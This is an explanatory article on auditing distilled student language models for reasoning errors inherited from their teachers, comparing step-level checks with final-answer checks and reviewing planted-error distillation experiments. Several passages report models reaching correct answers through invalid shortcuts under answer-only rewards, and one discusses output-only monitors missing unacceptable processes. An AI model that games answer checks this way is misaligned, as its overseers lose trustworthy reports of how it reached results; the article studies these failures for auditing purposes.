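# Checking reasoning steps versus checking final answers to catch errors a student model inherited from its teacher

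## Teachers, students and the two kinds of check

Knowledge distillation trains a small language model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. It is useful because the student costs much less to run. Students that solve problems in mathematics or medicine now usually learn to imitate the teacher's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the series of steps a model writes out before its answer. Training small models on the long traces of strong ones such as DeepSeek's R1 has become the main approach, according to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026).

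A student model can inherit its teacher's mistakes along with its skills. To find these mistakes, an auditor can compare the student's final answers with an answer key or check its written steps one by one. The two methods catch different errors, as a school fraction problem can show.

Suppose a teacher model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the 6 in both numbers. The answer is correct, but the step is invalid because 6 is not a common factor. It is only a shared digit, which stands for six units in 16 and six tens in 64. (Doron Zeilberger, in a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), retells the story of a lecturer who did this in an engineering course.) A student model that learns to strike out the shared digit also correctly simplifies 19/95 to 1/5 and 26/65 to 2/5, but it simplifies 12/24 to 1/4 instead of 1/2.

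Weisstein notes in *Anomalous Cancellation*, an entry in the reference work MathWorld, that the rule works for exactly four proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators. The fourth is 49/98. There are 360 proper two-digit fractions without zeros whose numerator ends in the digit that begins the denominator. The rule fails on 356 of them, but a student who used it would get full marks on a test made up of the other four.

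### How the error gets into the student

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) sets out the usual recipe. The developer starts with problems whose answers are known, and the teacher writes a trace and an answer for each. The developer throws away every trace whose answer does not match the known one and trains the student on the rest. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood

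L = −Σ log Pₛ(r, a | q),

where q is a problem, r and a are the teacher's trace and answer, and Pₛ is the probability that the student assigns to that text. The loss falls as the teacher's words become more probable to the student. Nothing in the formula separates a valid step from an invalid one, so "cancel the sixes" gets the same treatment as "divide both numbers by 16". The recipe does contain a safeguard, the discarding of wrong answers, but the 16/64 trace passes it.

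A second family of methods uses the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word) instead of, or in addition to, its written text. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) notes that this requires access to those probabilities and a vocabulary that both models share, which rules out many commercial teachers. In one variant, on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher grades every token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, describe a common grade based on how much more likely the token is under the teacher than under the student. A teacher can therefore pass on digit-cancelling without ever writing it down, as long as it assigns the move a higher probability than the student does when the student happens to produce it.

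### What counts as a step

Researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step. In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) report that definitions vary with the model, the problem and the purpose of the research, and they split traces at blank lines. Two earlier papers used single lines. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treated each line of a solution as a step, and in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained their model to write one step per line.

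Long modern traces are messier to split into steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) splits them wherever a sentence ends and a blank line follows. It doesn't use a language model for this because the splits vary between runs and the model may alter the text. *AbductionBench* (2026) does use a model, which is told to keep the trace's own numbering if there is any and otherwise to treat each inference as a step.

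How a model writes out its reasoning changes what a checker sees. If "the sixes cancel" is on its own line, that line is false. If the model writes "the sixes cancel, so 16/64 = 1/4", a single step contains both a false reason and a true equation. If it writes only "16/64 = 1/4", the trace contains no false statement.

Whether that last trace is faulty depends on the standard. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, look for the earliest step that commits to a false claim, and do not count a plausible claim as false merely because its justification is missing. They also allow a model to try an approach and drop it, provided it asserts nothing false along the way. Lightman and colleagues had human labellers mark a step negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if the case was doubtful. A prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is stricter and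 lists skipped steps and random guessing among the flaws. The bare equation passes the first standard but probably fails the third. These differences make error rates hard to compare across studies.

All of these standards concern what *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls validity. A trace is valid if its steps are correct under the rules of the domain and consistent with one another and with the conclusion. Validity is separate from faithfulness, which means that the trace reflects what the model relied on to reach its answer. A completely faithful trace can therefore be wrong from the first step.

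### The checks and the tools

A final-answer check compares only the end result with a reference answer or a test. Uesato and colleagues could do this by matching strings for grade-school problems with whole-number answers. A step-level check judges whether each step of the trace is correct, which requires understanding the solution. Experts can do this, but they are slow and expensive, and most of the alternatives are models.

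An outcome reward model (ORM) is trained to read a whole solution and give it one score, the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model (PRM) scores the correctness of each step, given the problem and the previous steps. In slightly simplified notation from *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an ORM computes p = ORM(q, x) for a problem q and solution x, and a PRM computes pₜ = PRM(q, x₁, …, xₜ) for step t. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs that output only the score from those that first write a critique of the step and derive the score from it.

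A model judge is a general language model prompted to assess a step or a solution. The judge in *Beyond Correctness* must flag flawed reasoning even when the answer is correct, and identify the earliest flawed step.

The outcome reward model is hard to classify because it takes the steps as input but learns from labels based on the final answer. Developers usually assign these labels with an automatic answer check, which, as Lightman and colleagues acknowledge, mislabels solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The check would label the 16/64 trace as correct.

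Recall and the false alarm rate describe how well any of these checks performs. Recall is the share of real errors that the check flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound steps or solutions that it wrongly flags. Neither is very useful alone. When Yeadon and colleagues had eight models look for errors in physics solutions without the reference answers, a DeepSeek model had the highest recall, 97%, but also a false alarm rate of 92%, because it flagged almost everything.

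### Four cases

A solution's answer can be right or wrong, and its steps can be sound or faulty, which makes four combinations. Yeadon and colleagues labelled answers and steps separately in 237 solutions that three frontier models wrote for 79 hard physics questions. The last column shows their counts for each combination.

| Answer | Steps | Example | Final-answer check | Step-level check | Physics solutions |
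|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | 16/64: divide both numbers by 16, get 1/4 | Passes it, correctly | Should pass it; a flag is a false alarm | 130 |
| Right | Faulty | 16/64: cancel the sixes, get 1/4 | Passes it; cannot detect the error | Can flag the step | 24 |
| Wrong | Faulty | 12/24: cancel the twos, get 1/4 | Flags it, without locating the error | Can flag and locate the error | 83 |
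| Wrong | Sound | 12/24: divide both numbers by 12, get 1/2, but the answer key has 1/4 | Flags it, wrongly | Should pass it | 0 |

The bottom row is empty because Yeadon and colleagues had cleaned up both the answer key and the questions. If every step is sound, including the one that states the result, a wrong answer usually means that one of these is at fault. Of 99 questions they reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically defective. They also dropped a question on metal fatigue whose key assumed ten million load cycles, although one million is an equally standard choice. An auditor using an uncleaned test set should expect some solutions in this row, and for those, checking the steps protects the student from a bad key.

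The two checks differ in the second row. Comparing final answers with the key, if done perfectly, catches all 83 wrong answers but none of the 24 right answers with faulty steps. Its recall over all 107 faulty solutions is therefore 78%.

Most of the 24 errors were not serious. In 22 cases the conclusion did not depend on the error, because the model repaired it or made it on a side branch, it concerned a supplementary claim, or it did not affect the result. Only two were like the fraction, with a correct answer and no valid argument for it. This is a small sample from strong models, and weaker ones may reach correct answers through invalid reasoning in more ways. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a four-billion-parameter model trained with rewards for correct answers only. The paper uses 16/64 to illustrate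 "numerical coincidence", one of six patterns. The others include testing a few cases and declaring a general law, dividing by a quantity without ruling out zero, and jumping to the correct result with no derivation.

### Three things called inherited

An inherited error is a mistake the student makes more often because it trained on this teacher. The term covers three different things.

The simplest inherited error is a copied wrong step. The student sees 16/64, or a similar fraction, and cancels the sixes because its training text contained that step. An auditor can in principle find the line it came from. Traces contain more wrong steps than their final answers suggest, since they often include attempts that the teacher later abandoned. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* argues that these failed steps keep biasing the teacher's own reasoning after it backtracks. A student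 trained on the full trace learns from them too.

A student can also copy a bad habit of reasoning and apply it to problems the teacher never showed it. Turning 12/24 into 1/4 is an example. Searching the training data for that line would find nothing, because the filter on answers would have removed it. Habits can be quite mechanical. Li and colleagues used teachers that sometimes ended a list one item early, and found that whether students picked this up depended heavily on the training method. In *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a small Llama model was trained on another model's traces. After training, its attention, the internal weighting of earlier text, was concentrated on more of the same sentences as its teacher's. This is indirect evidence that students copy more than wording, but it doesn't show that the student reasons badly in the same places as its teacher.

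The student can also make errors that the teacher never made in any form. It picks up an expert style without the knowledge behind it, and writes falsehoods in that style. Asked to simplify 26/65, it might write, "The greatest common divisor is 11, so the fraction reduces to 2/5." The sentence sounds competent and the answer is right, but the greatest common divisor is 13. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) was an early description of the general pattern, in models that had learned ChatGPT's fluent, confident style but were less factual. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found it in medical reasoning, where a student's steps became less accurate after training on a teacher whose own steps were more accurate.

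Removing bad steps from the teacher's traces stops the student from copying them and may stop it from picking up the habit. It does little about errors of manner, because in those cases the teacher's text contains no errors to remove.

### Why a wrong step matters when the answer is right

Jiang and colleagues argue that errors in the reasoning trace matter even if the final answer is correct and the trace does not show how the model reached it. Their reason is that people and programs use the trace as text, and a false statement in it does harm when somebody relies on it.

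A doctor may read a model's reasoning trace as the justification for a diagnosis, to see which evidence counted and which alternatives the model excluded. The letter of a multiple-choice option contains none of that information. Uesato and colleagues make the same point about schools, where a pupil needs a correct method for reaching the answer. A pupil who reads a trace that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes sees the right answer but learns a rule that fails almost everywhere.

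The second use is oversight, where some safety researchers propose that one model read another's reasoning trace and flag signs of trouble. Yeadon and colleagues tested this on ordinary reasoning errors because a right answer with faulty steps resembles a more worrying case, in which a system produces an acceptable output by an unacceptable process, and a monitor that checks only the output would miss the problem in both cases.

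Traces also become training data for further students and for models that check steps. A filter on final answers keeps the student's work on 19/95 and 26/65 and discards its work on 12/24. This is worse than missing the error, because the next student sees digit-cancelling only where it succeeds.

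## Establishing which errors the student took from its teacher

Suppose an auditor finds that a distilled student simplifies 12/24 to 1/4 by cancelling the 2s, and that its teacher does the same. The student may have learned this from the teacher. Or it may have made the error before distillation began, or started making it during training for reasons unrelated to the teacher's mistakes. The source of the error matters because replacing the teacher or cleaning its traces only helps if the error came from the teacher.

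### Why a shared wrong answer proves little

Language models with no known connection often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In another set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

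Agreement was higher between models from the same company, between models with the same architecture, and between more accurate models. A teacher and its student often come from the same family, so they would probably share many errors even without distillation.

Some wrong options also attract almost every model. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for this. They take the cases where at least one of two models is wrong and compute the share in which both give the same wrong answer. They then compare this share with the one they would expect from unrelated models:

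expected share = h · e₁e₂ / (e₁ + e₂ − e₁e₂),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two models' error rates. The factor h comes from all the other models in the study, and is the chance that two of them pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student each get 30% of questions wrong and their observed share is 15%. If three wrong options were equally attractive, h would be 1/3 and the expected share about 6%. If h is 0.6, the expected share is nearly 11%, and most of the apparent link disappears. An auditor can do this calculation with a panel of models that have no connection to the teacher. Any remaining agreement may still come from a shared architecture or shared pretraining data, so the auditor also needs to check what changed during distillation.

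### Four measurements on the same prompts

The auditor first defines the error narrowly enough to count it, for instance "strikes out a digit that appears in both numerator and denominator". The next step is to choose prompts that were not in the training data and that give the model an opportunity to make the error. The auditor then measures how often it occurs in

- the student before distillation,
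- the student after distillation,
- the teacher, and
- a control student, which starts from the same checkpoint and trains on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with a teacher that does not make the error.

The best estimate of how much this teacher contributed to the student's errors is the distilled student's error rate minus the control student's. Subtracting the untrained student's error rate instead is less reliable, because any training can change a model's behavior.

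| Untrained student | Distilled student | Control student | Teacher | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Low | High | Inherited from this teacher |
| Low | High | Low | Low | Inherited through the teacher's manner, since there was little to copy |
| Low | High | High | Any | A side effect of the training |
| High | High | High | Any | The student's own error |
| High | High | Low | High | The student's own error, which a better teacher would have removed |

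An experiment by Li and colleagues shows why the control is necessary. They built a student that often ran past the end of an eight-item list but never stopped short, and trained it with a teacher that sometimes stopped after seven items. The student no longer overran, but it now stopped short in 9% of its samples. Overcorrection doesn't explain this, because a control teacher that always stopped after the eighth item eliminated the overrun just as completely, and its student stopped short in under 0.1% of samples. The early stopping therefore came from the teacher's error.

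Outside the laboratory, an auditor rarely has a clean copy of the teacher. The auditor can instead use a different teacher, such as the weaker one in the medical audit by Jiang and colleagues, but this comparison can't reveal errors that both teachers make. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used a frozen copy of the untrained student as the control teacher. This copy has nothing new to pass on, so any change in its student must come from the training procedure.

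The prompts must match down to their formatting. Li and colleagues found that their training code had added an empty reasoning block to some prompts. One teacher left out the opening bracket of its list in 22.4% of samples with the block, while no type of error reached 2% without it.

The teacher should also answer from the prompt alone, without any of the student's text. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment on 85 wrong solutions by a small Qwen3 student to mathematics problems that its teacher usually solved. The teacher reached the student's wrong answer 1% of the time when it started from the problem alone, and 35% of the time when it had to continue from most of the student's solution. An auditor who measured the teacher the second way would blame it for errors that began with the student.

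If the developer gave the teacher the known answers while it wrote the training traces, the teacher's error rate on prompts without the answers may differ from its error rate in those traces. The auditor should then also count the errors in the traces.

### An experiment with a planted error

When an error occurs naturally, nobody knows exactly how often the teacher makes it or what the student would have done if the teacher didn't make it. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by planting errors themselves. In their main task, a model receives eight items, either products or product reviews, and has to return a list of scores in JSON, a standard data format. They fine-tuned the teachers on lists, about one in five of which ended after the seventh item. The teachers then ended the list early in 19% to 22% of samples on new prompts, while the untrained students did so in at most one sample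 out of 808.

Li and colleagues distilled each student for 42 steps of 128 prompts, using two forms of on-policy distillation. One compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's using forward Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the other uses reverse KL. For reference, they also trained students in the ordinary way on text the teacher had written. The table shows the percentage of samples in which the teacher closed the list early, and the rise in the student's rate in percentage points.

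| Student and teacher | Teacher's rate | Rise with reverse KL | Rise with forward KL | Rise with teacher-written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | 19.4 | under 0.05 | 13.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3B, 8B | 21.8 | 0 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 9B | 22.0 | under 0.05 | 19.7 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, 9B | 22.0 | 0 | 16.4 | 23.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 9B | 22.0 | −0.1 | 14.8 | 22.6 |
| Olmo 3 7B, 32B | 20.8 | 0 | 23.4 | 20.0 |

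Training with forward KL passed the planted error from teacher to student in all four model families, while training with reverse KL did not pass it on in any of them. Li and colleagues got the same result with a different planted error, in which the teacher repeated an item's ID, in the two families where they tested it.

The students in the last column started from an earlier checkpoint and trained for 71 steps, so that comparison is not strict. Li and colleagues ran a closer one on Qwen3, with the same starting student, prompts, learning rate and number of steps (42) as the reverse KL run. There, training on the teacher's text raised the error rate by 10.1 points. Most distillation of reasoning traces uses teacher-written text, so an auditor should expect it to pass on errors of this kind.

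### Forward and reverse KL

Consider the moment after the seventh item, when the model either closes the list or continues. Let q be the teacher's probability of closing it, which is the error, and p the student's. KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are by averaging the logarithm of their ratio. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, give the general definitions, which for two options become

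forward KL = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

reverse KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Forward KL weights the options by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises the student heavily for rarely doing what its teacher often does. Reverse KL weights them by the student's probabilities and mainly penalises the student for doing things its teacher rarely does.

In the experiment, the forward-KL version samples a next token from the teacher at every point in the student's answer and trains the student to predict it. With q = 0.2, the teacher samples the closing bracket on one visit in five. The reverse-KL version grades only the token the student wrote. A student with p = 0.0007 closes the list about once in 1,400 visits, so the teacher almost never grades an early close.

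Piskorz and colleagues stress that whether the teacher or the student writes the training text is a separate choice from the direction of the KL divergence. Developers can combine the two choices freely, but they usually use forward KL with teacher-written text and reverse KL with student-written text.

Training changes the student's scores (logits) for the options, which determine their probabilities. The convenient quantity to follow is the log-odds of the error, logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). For forward KL, the slope of the loss with respect to an option's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's. A small training step of size η therefore raises the score for closing by η(q − p) and lowers the score for continuing by the same amount. The log-odds are the difference between the two scores, so they change by

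2η(q − p) under forward KL.

The same calculation for reverse KL gives

2η p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p) under reverse KL.

Because of the factor p in front, the whole expression is tiny when p is tiny, however often the teacher makes the error. For q = 0.2 and p = 0.0007, logit q is −1.39 and logit p is −7.26, a gap of 5.88. Multiplying by 2 and by p(1 − p) ≈ 0.0007 gives a push of about 0.008 per unit of η. The forward-KL push is 2 × 0.1993, or about 0.4, which is nearly 50 times as strong.

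| Student's probability p | Reverse-KL push | Forward-KL push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0007 | 0.008 | 0.399 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.380 |
| 0.03 | 0.122 | 0.340 |
| 0.10 | 0.146 | 0.200 |

These are Li and colleagues' figures for q = 0.2. The reverse-KL push grows as the error becomes more common, so once a student begins to make the error, its error rate rises faster. Both expressions are zero when p = q. With enough training, either method should bring the student to the teacher's error rate, and the methods differ only in how soon.

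Li and colleagues tested this explanation with a version of reverse KL that compares the probabilities of every possible next token, so that the error counts even when the student does not write it. This version still passed on almost nothing to Qwen3 in 42 steps. They then increased its push at the decision after the seventh item to match the size of forward KL's, keeping its direction the same and leaving the push elsewhere in the text unchanged. With this change, the Qwen3 student closed early in 20% of samples and the Llama student in 24%. Tripling the original push instead gave 7% on Qwen3. This is good evidence that the size of the push at that one decision accounts for the contrast.

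The formulas poorly predict how quickly a student adopts the error. The reverse-KL formula implied a rise of 1.7 points for the clean Qwen3 student after 42 steps, but Li and colleagues observed none. It also implied that no student would adopt the error in a run five times as long, but some did. All of a model's decisions share the same parameters, so training on other parts of the text shifts this decision too. Li and colleagues use the formula only to predict which method passes on the error and what the final error rate will be.

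### When reverse KL does pass on errors

Students trained with reverse KL can still adopt their teachers' mistakes in runs longer than 42 steps. Of eight Qwen3 students trained this way for 210 steps, three adopted the error and ended at 17% to 20%, about the teacher's rate. The other five stayed at or below one sample in 800. On the same task, two of eight Olmo 3 students adopted the error, but only one of 24 Llama students did. An audit at step 42 would have passed all of these students, so a developer might have wrongly concluded that reverse KL protects students from their teachers' mistakes.

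A student that already makes the error, even very rarely, adopts it much sooner. Li and colleagues prepared Qwen3 students with different starting error rates and trained them with reverse KL for the usual 42 steps. The error rate rose by 1 point on average when it started at 0.05%, and by 11.7 points when it started at 0.11%. The threshold was somewhat higher for a Qwen3.5 student, between 0.09% and 0.33%.

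These rates are so low that an ordinary test can miss the errors. A student that errs in 0.11% of samples has about a 41% chance of making no errors in 800 independent samples. The auditor would need around 2,700 samples for a 95% chance of finding even one error, so a claim that the untrained student never makes a particular error needs a large sample to support it.

Some training recipes also push the student beyond the teacher, on the theory that it helps to exaggerate whatever made the teacher better. This can make an inherited error more common in the student than in the teacher. One Qwen3 student started with the error in 1.3% of its samples. Plain reverse KL raised the rate by 19.8 percentage points, to around the teacher's level, and a recipe that pushed the student further raised it by 48.1 points.

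### Why the audit must sample

Developers often test models with greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it hides any error that is less likely than the correct choice. A student that closes the list early with probability 0.2 and continues it with probability 0.8 will always continue it under greedy decoding.

The Qwen3 students trained with forward KL closed the list early in about 13% of samples, yet 99.7% of their greedy outputs were valid. Greedy decoding did reveal some of the damage in the Llama and Olmo 3 students, so it is unreliable but not useless. Li and colleagues recommend sampling at temperature 1, which means drawing each token according to the model's probabilities. They drew four samples for each held-out prompt.

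The same problem would arise with fractions. A student that cancels digits in a fifth of its attempts and divides properly in the rest would look perfect under greedy decoding. A majority vote over many samples would also hide the errors, so the auditor should count them in the individual samples.

Scoring scripts can also hide errors by repairing or skipping malformed outputs. Li and colleagues looked at 13 groups of saved models, each containing both healthy and failing models. In 62% of groups, the model with the best score on readable outputs was a failing one, compared with 30% for a random pick. The sample is small and the uncertainty wide, but the remedy is easy to apply. When malformed outputs counted as zero, the model with the best score was never a failing one.

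### From list endings to reasoning steps

All of these planted errors concern output format or SQL, the language for querying databases. None is a mistake in mathematical reasoning, and each depends mostly on one token. The SQL errors are the closest to reasoning mistakes. In one, the teacher changed LIMIT 1 to LIMIT 2, so the query still ran but could return the wrong result. The teacher made this error in 12.9% of eligible samples. Training with forward KL brought the student's error rate to 13.5% when every training prompt involved the decision, and reverse KL left it at zero.

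Another SQL teacher sometimes added a fixed sentence after the query. Students trained with forward KL also learned to keep writing after the query, but none of them wrote the teacher's sentence. They kept writing in 25% of eligible samples, compared with 14% for the teacher. When a teacher sometimes inserted a particular false ID ten tokens long, a student trained with forward KL learned to invent IDs but never produced that one. An auditor who searched for the teacher's exact words would have found nothing in either case. It is better to count errors by kind, such as "invents an ID" or "cancels a digit".

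Tang and Yang's experiment is closer to multi-step reasoning, although what their teachers passed on was correct. They invented arithmetic-like operations whose results came from random tables, so a model could learn the results only by memorising them. Some teachers had memorised extra tables, and others could combine results in a branching calculation. Reverse KL passed on the skill well, with students solving 79% of calculations with unfamiliar branching structures, against under 1% for the control. It passed on the tables poorly. One Qwen3 student reached 11% accuracy with reverse KL, compared with 54% with forward KL.

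If students learn errors the way they learn correct material, a student trained with reverse KL should learn a false fact slowly but may quickly learn a bad procedure made of steps it already knows. Digit-cancelling looks more like the second case, since any student can already strike out a digit. This is a guess based on correct material, and it needs to be tested with a planted reasoning error.

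Li and colleagues also listed phrases typical of a mathematics teacher and noted how often the untrained student used them. After training with about 57 times the budget of the main experiment, the student had adopted these phrases whether or not it had used them before. Under reverse KL, it typically closed 97% of the gap to the teacher for phrases absent from its 1,024 starting samples. Phrases are not errors, and most of these phrases consisted of words the student already used. Still, the result should make an auditor cautious about assuming that a teacher's way of reasoning transfers as slowly as rare list errors.

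*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a method for tracing copied steps. It scores each sentence in a distilled student's solution under the teacher, the original student and the distilled student. The score is the geometric mean of the sentence's token probabilities, given the text before it, which keeps long sentences comparable with short ones. If the teacher's score is clearly higher than the original student's, the sentence counts as the teacher's. If those two scores are close but the distilled student's is clearly different, usually higher, the sentence counts as "boosted", meaning that the teacher and the original student could both already produce it and training made it more likely.

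Liu and colleagues applied this to competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. In two students distilled from DeepSeek models, teacher sentences were more common in solutions with correct answers, while boosted sentences were more common in solutions with wrong answers. This suggests that some errors after distillation come from habits the student already had, which training strengthened. But they did not mark individual sentences as right or wrong, so the result does not show which faulty steps came from the teacher. No published experiment appears to have planted a wrong reasoning step at a known rate and followed it into a student, the way Li and colleagues did with list endings.

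An auditor with access to the probabilities could run the same calculation on the steps that a checker has flagged. However, the calculation scores each sentence after the student's own preceding text, and the experiment with the 85 wrong solutions showed that a teacher tends to follow a student's mistake once it is in that text. A later wrong step may therefore look like the teacher's even though the teacher would never have made it alone. The first wrong step in a trace is the safest one to score, and the teacher's error rate on the prompt alone provides a second check.

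## Checking final answers and counting what passes

Developers usually tell the student model to put its final answer in a box, and a script extracts the answer and compares it with the reference. The script has to treat equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, as equal. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) accept any number within 5% of the reference and test formulas for algebraic equivalence. That margin suits physical estimates, but it would also accept 104 in a counting problem whose answer is 100. For code, the reference is usually a set of tests, and the program must pass all of them.

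Developers use the same check to filter the teacher's traces before training, which they call rejection sampling. Even when the teacher makes several attempts at each problem, some hard problems drop out entirely because no attempt passes. In *HEAL* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-32B tried problems from the 2025 AIME, a US school mathematics competition, 64 times each and failed every attempt on about 13% of the hard ones.

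Checking a final answer against a reference takes very little compute. It doesn't require understanding the solution, so a fluent or confident style doesn't affect the result. If the reference is correct, the check flags every error that changes the answer, however subtle. It doesn't work for proofs, which have no single final answer, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*.

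### Recall is the share of errors that change the answer

Suppose N of a student's solutions contain an inherited error, and W of those N end in a wrong answer. With a sound key and reliable extraction, the check flags those W and misses the rest, so

recall = W / N.

The recall of a final-answer check, meaning the share of flawed solutions it catches, depends on the questions as much as on the student. For digit-cancelling, recall is 0% on the four fractions where the rule gives the right answer and 99% on all 360. In the physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues labelled, recall was 78%. None of the studies below traced its errors to a teacher, so they measure how often reasoning errors in general get past the check.

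### Why wrong steps end in right answers

Checking final answers misses more failed reasoning when a question has few possible answers. If a student guesses blindly among four options, a quarter of its guesses will pass. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in a thousand. Models rarely guess blindly, though. Ren and colleagues found invalid shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a difficult physics test, and in 42% on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. They suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and verify than formulas, but they have not shown that this causes the difference.

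Some mistakes don't change the final answer because the question doesn't require enough precision. In one solution that Wang and colleagues collected, a model put ∛4 + ∛2 + 1 at about 3.32, when it is about 3.85. The question needed only the whole-number part, which is 3 either way. A mistake can also lead to the right answer by coincidence. Yeadon and colleagues describe a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model answered "lowers" because the amplitude falls, which is the wrong quantity, but the frequency falls too.

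Models that write long traces also recover from errors. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces from five models. Reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace, and most of their wrong steps played no part in deriving the final answer. A model judge decided which steps were wrong, so the second finding depends partly on the judge's accuracy.

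Sometimes a model already has the answer before it does any reasoning. Mang and colleagues made a small model answer competition questions without reasoning and looked at its 64 most probable answers. Depending on the test, these included the right answer for 33% to 73% of the problems. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had earlier jumped to the correct result with no derivation, and 63% for problems where its right answer had come with other kinds of faulty steps. The researchers think the model had probably memorised some answers during pretraining, though their evidence is only correlational. Widely published questions are therefore a poor choice for checking final answers, because a student can fail at the reasoning and still produce the right answer.

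### How often it happens

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. They chose questions that a four-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Of the larger models' right answers, the share with faulty reasoning was

- 4 of 29 (13.8%) for GPT-5,
- 8 of 27 (29.6%) for Gemini 2.5 Pro,
- 11 of 26 (42.3%) for Claude Sonnet 4, and
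- 12 of 25 (48%) for o4-mini.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary questions, because the selection favoured problems that invite bad reasoning. The samples are also small, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5 is wide, from about 5% to 31%.

Wang and colleagues asked whether the problem goes away when a model makes many attempts and a reward model picks the best one. Human annotators read the solutions step by step and marked a solution with a right answer as faulty if it skipped essential steps or contained a logical, computational or conceptual error. They could ignore slips that did not affect the result. The gap between the automatic and human scores remained at every number of attempts. Faulty solutions were more common on harder tests, and on AIME they were more common among general models than among models specialised in mathematics. A specialised model with 1.5 billion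 parameters had a lower rate of faulty solutions than a general one with 70 billion. The study covered Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models, but no models that write long reasoning traces.

The faulty solutions inflated pass@N the most. This score counts a problem as solved if any of N attempts gives the right answer. A model that has no sound way to solve a problem but reaches the right answer by luck in 1% of attempts still has a 92% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵⁶) of at least one success in 256 attempts. Likewise, in rejection sampling, a developer who keeps sampling until the teacher gets a hard problem right will tend to collect lucky traces for the problems that the teacher can't solve.

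Ren and colleagues collected 3,528 solutions to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from eleven models from 2026. They had a panel of language models look for invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula and checking only that it fits. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers used one. The table shows six of the models. Its last column, calculated from the paper's figures, is the share of shortcut solutions that ended in a wrong answer, which is the recall of a final-answer check on shortcuts.

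| Model | Right answers | Right answers that used a shortcut | Recall of a final-answer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 54% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 93% |

As the two right-hand columns show, GPT-4.1 has the highest share of right answers that used a shortcut, yet the check would flag 93% of its shortcuts because nearly all of them gave wrong answers. GPT-5.5 guesses correctly more often, so the check would flag only about half of its shortcuts. This suggests that filtering by answer works worst on traces from strong teachers, the ones developers most want to use.

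A shortcut doesn't always contain a false step. In one example from Ren and colleagues' paper, a problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied the primes it found until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory, but the multiplication does prove that the answer is correct.

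Compared with experts on about 300 solutions, the panel found 61% of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel's misses outnumbered its false alarms. That was true on the expert-labelled set, where 35% of solutions used shortcuts, but with the same error rates the panel would overcount shortcuts whenever their true share was below about 30%. Most of the rates for right answers are below that, so they are better read as rough estimates. On easy problems the panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions, so its false alarm rate there must be much lower than 17%.

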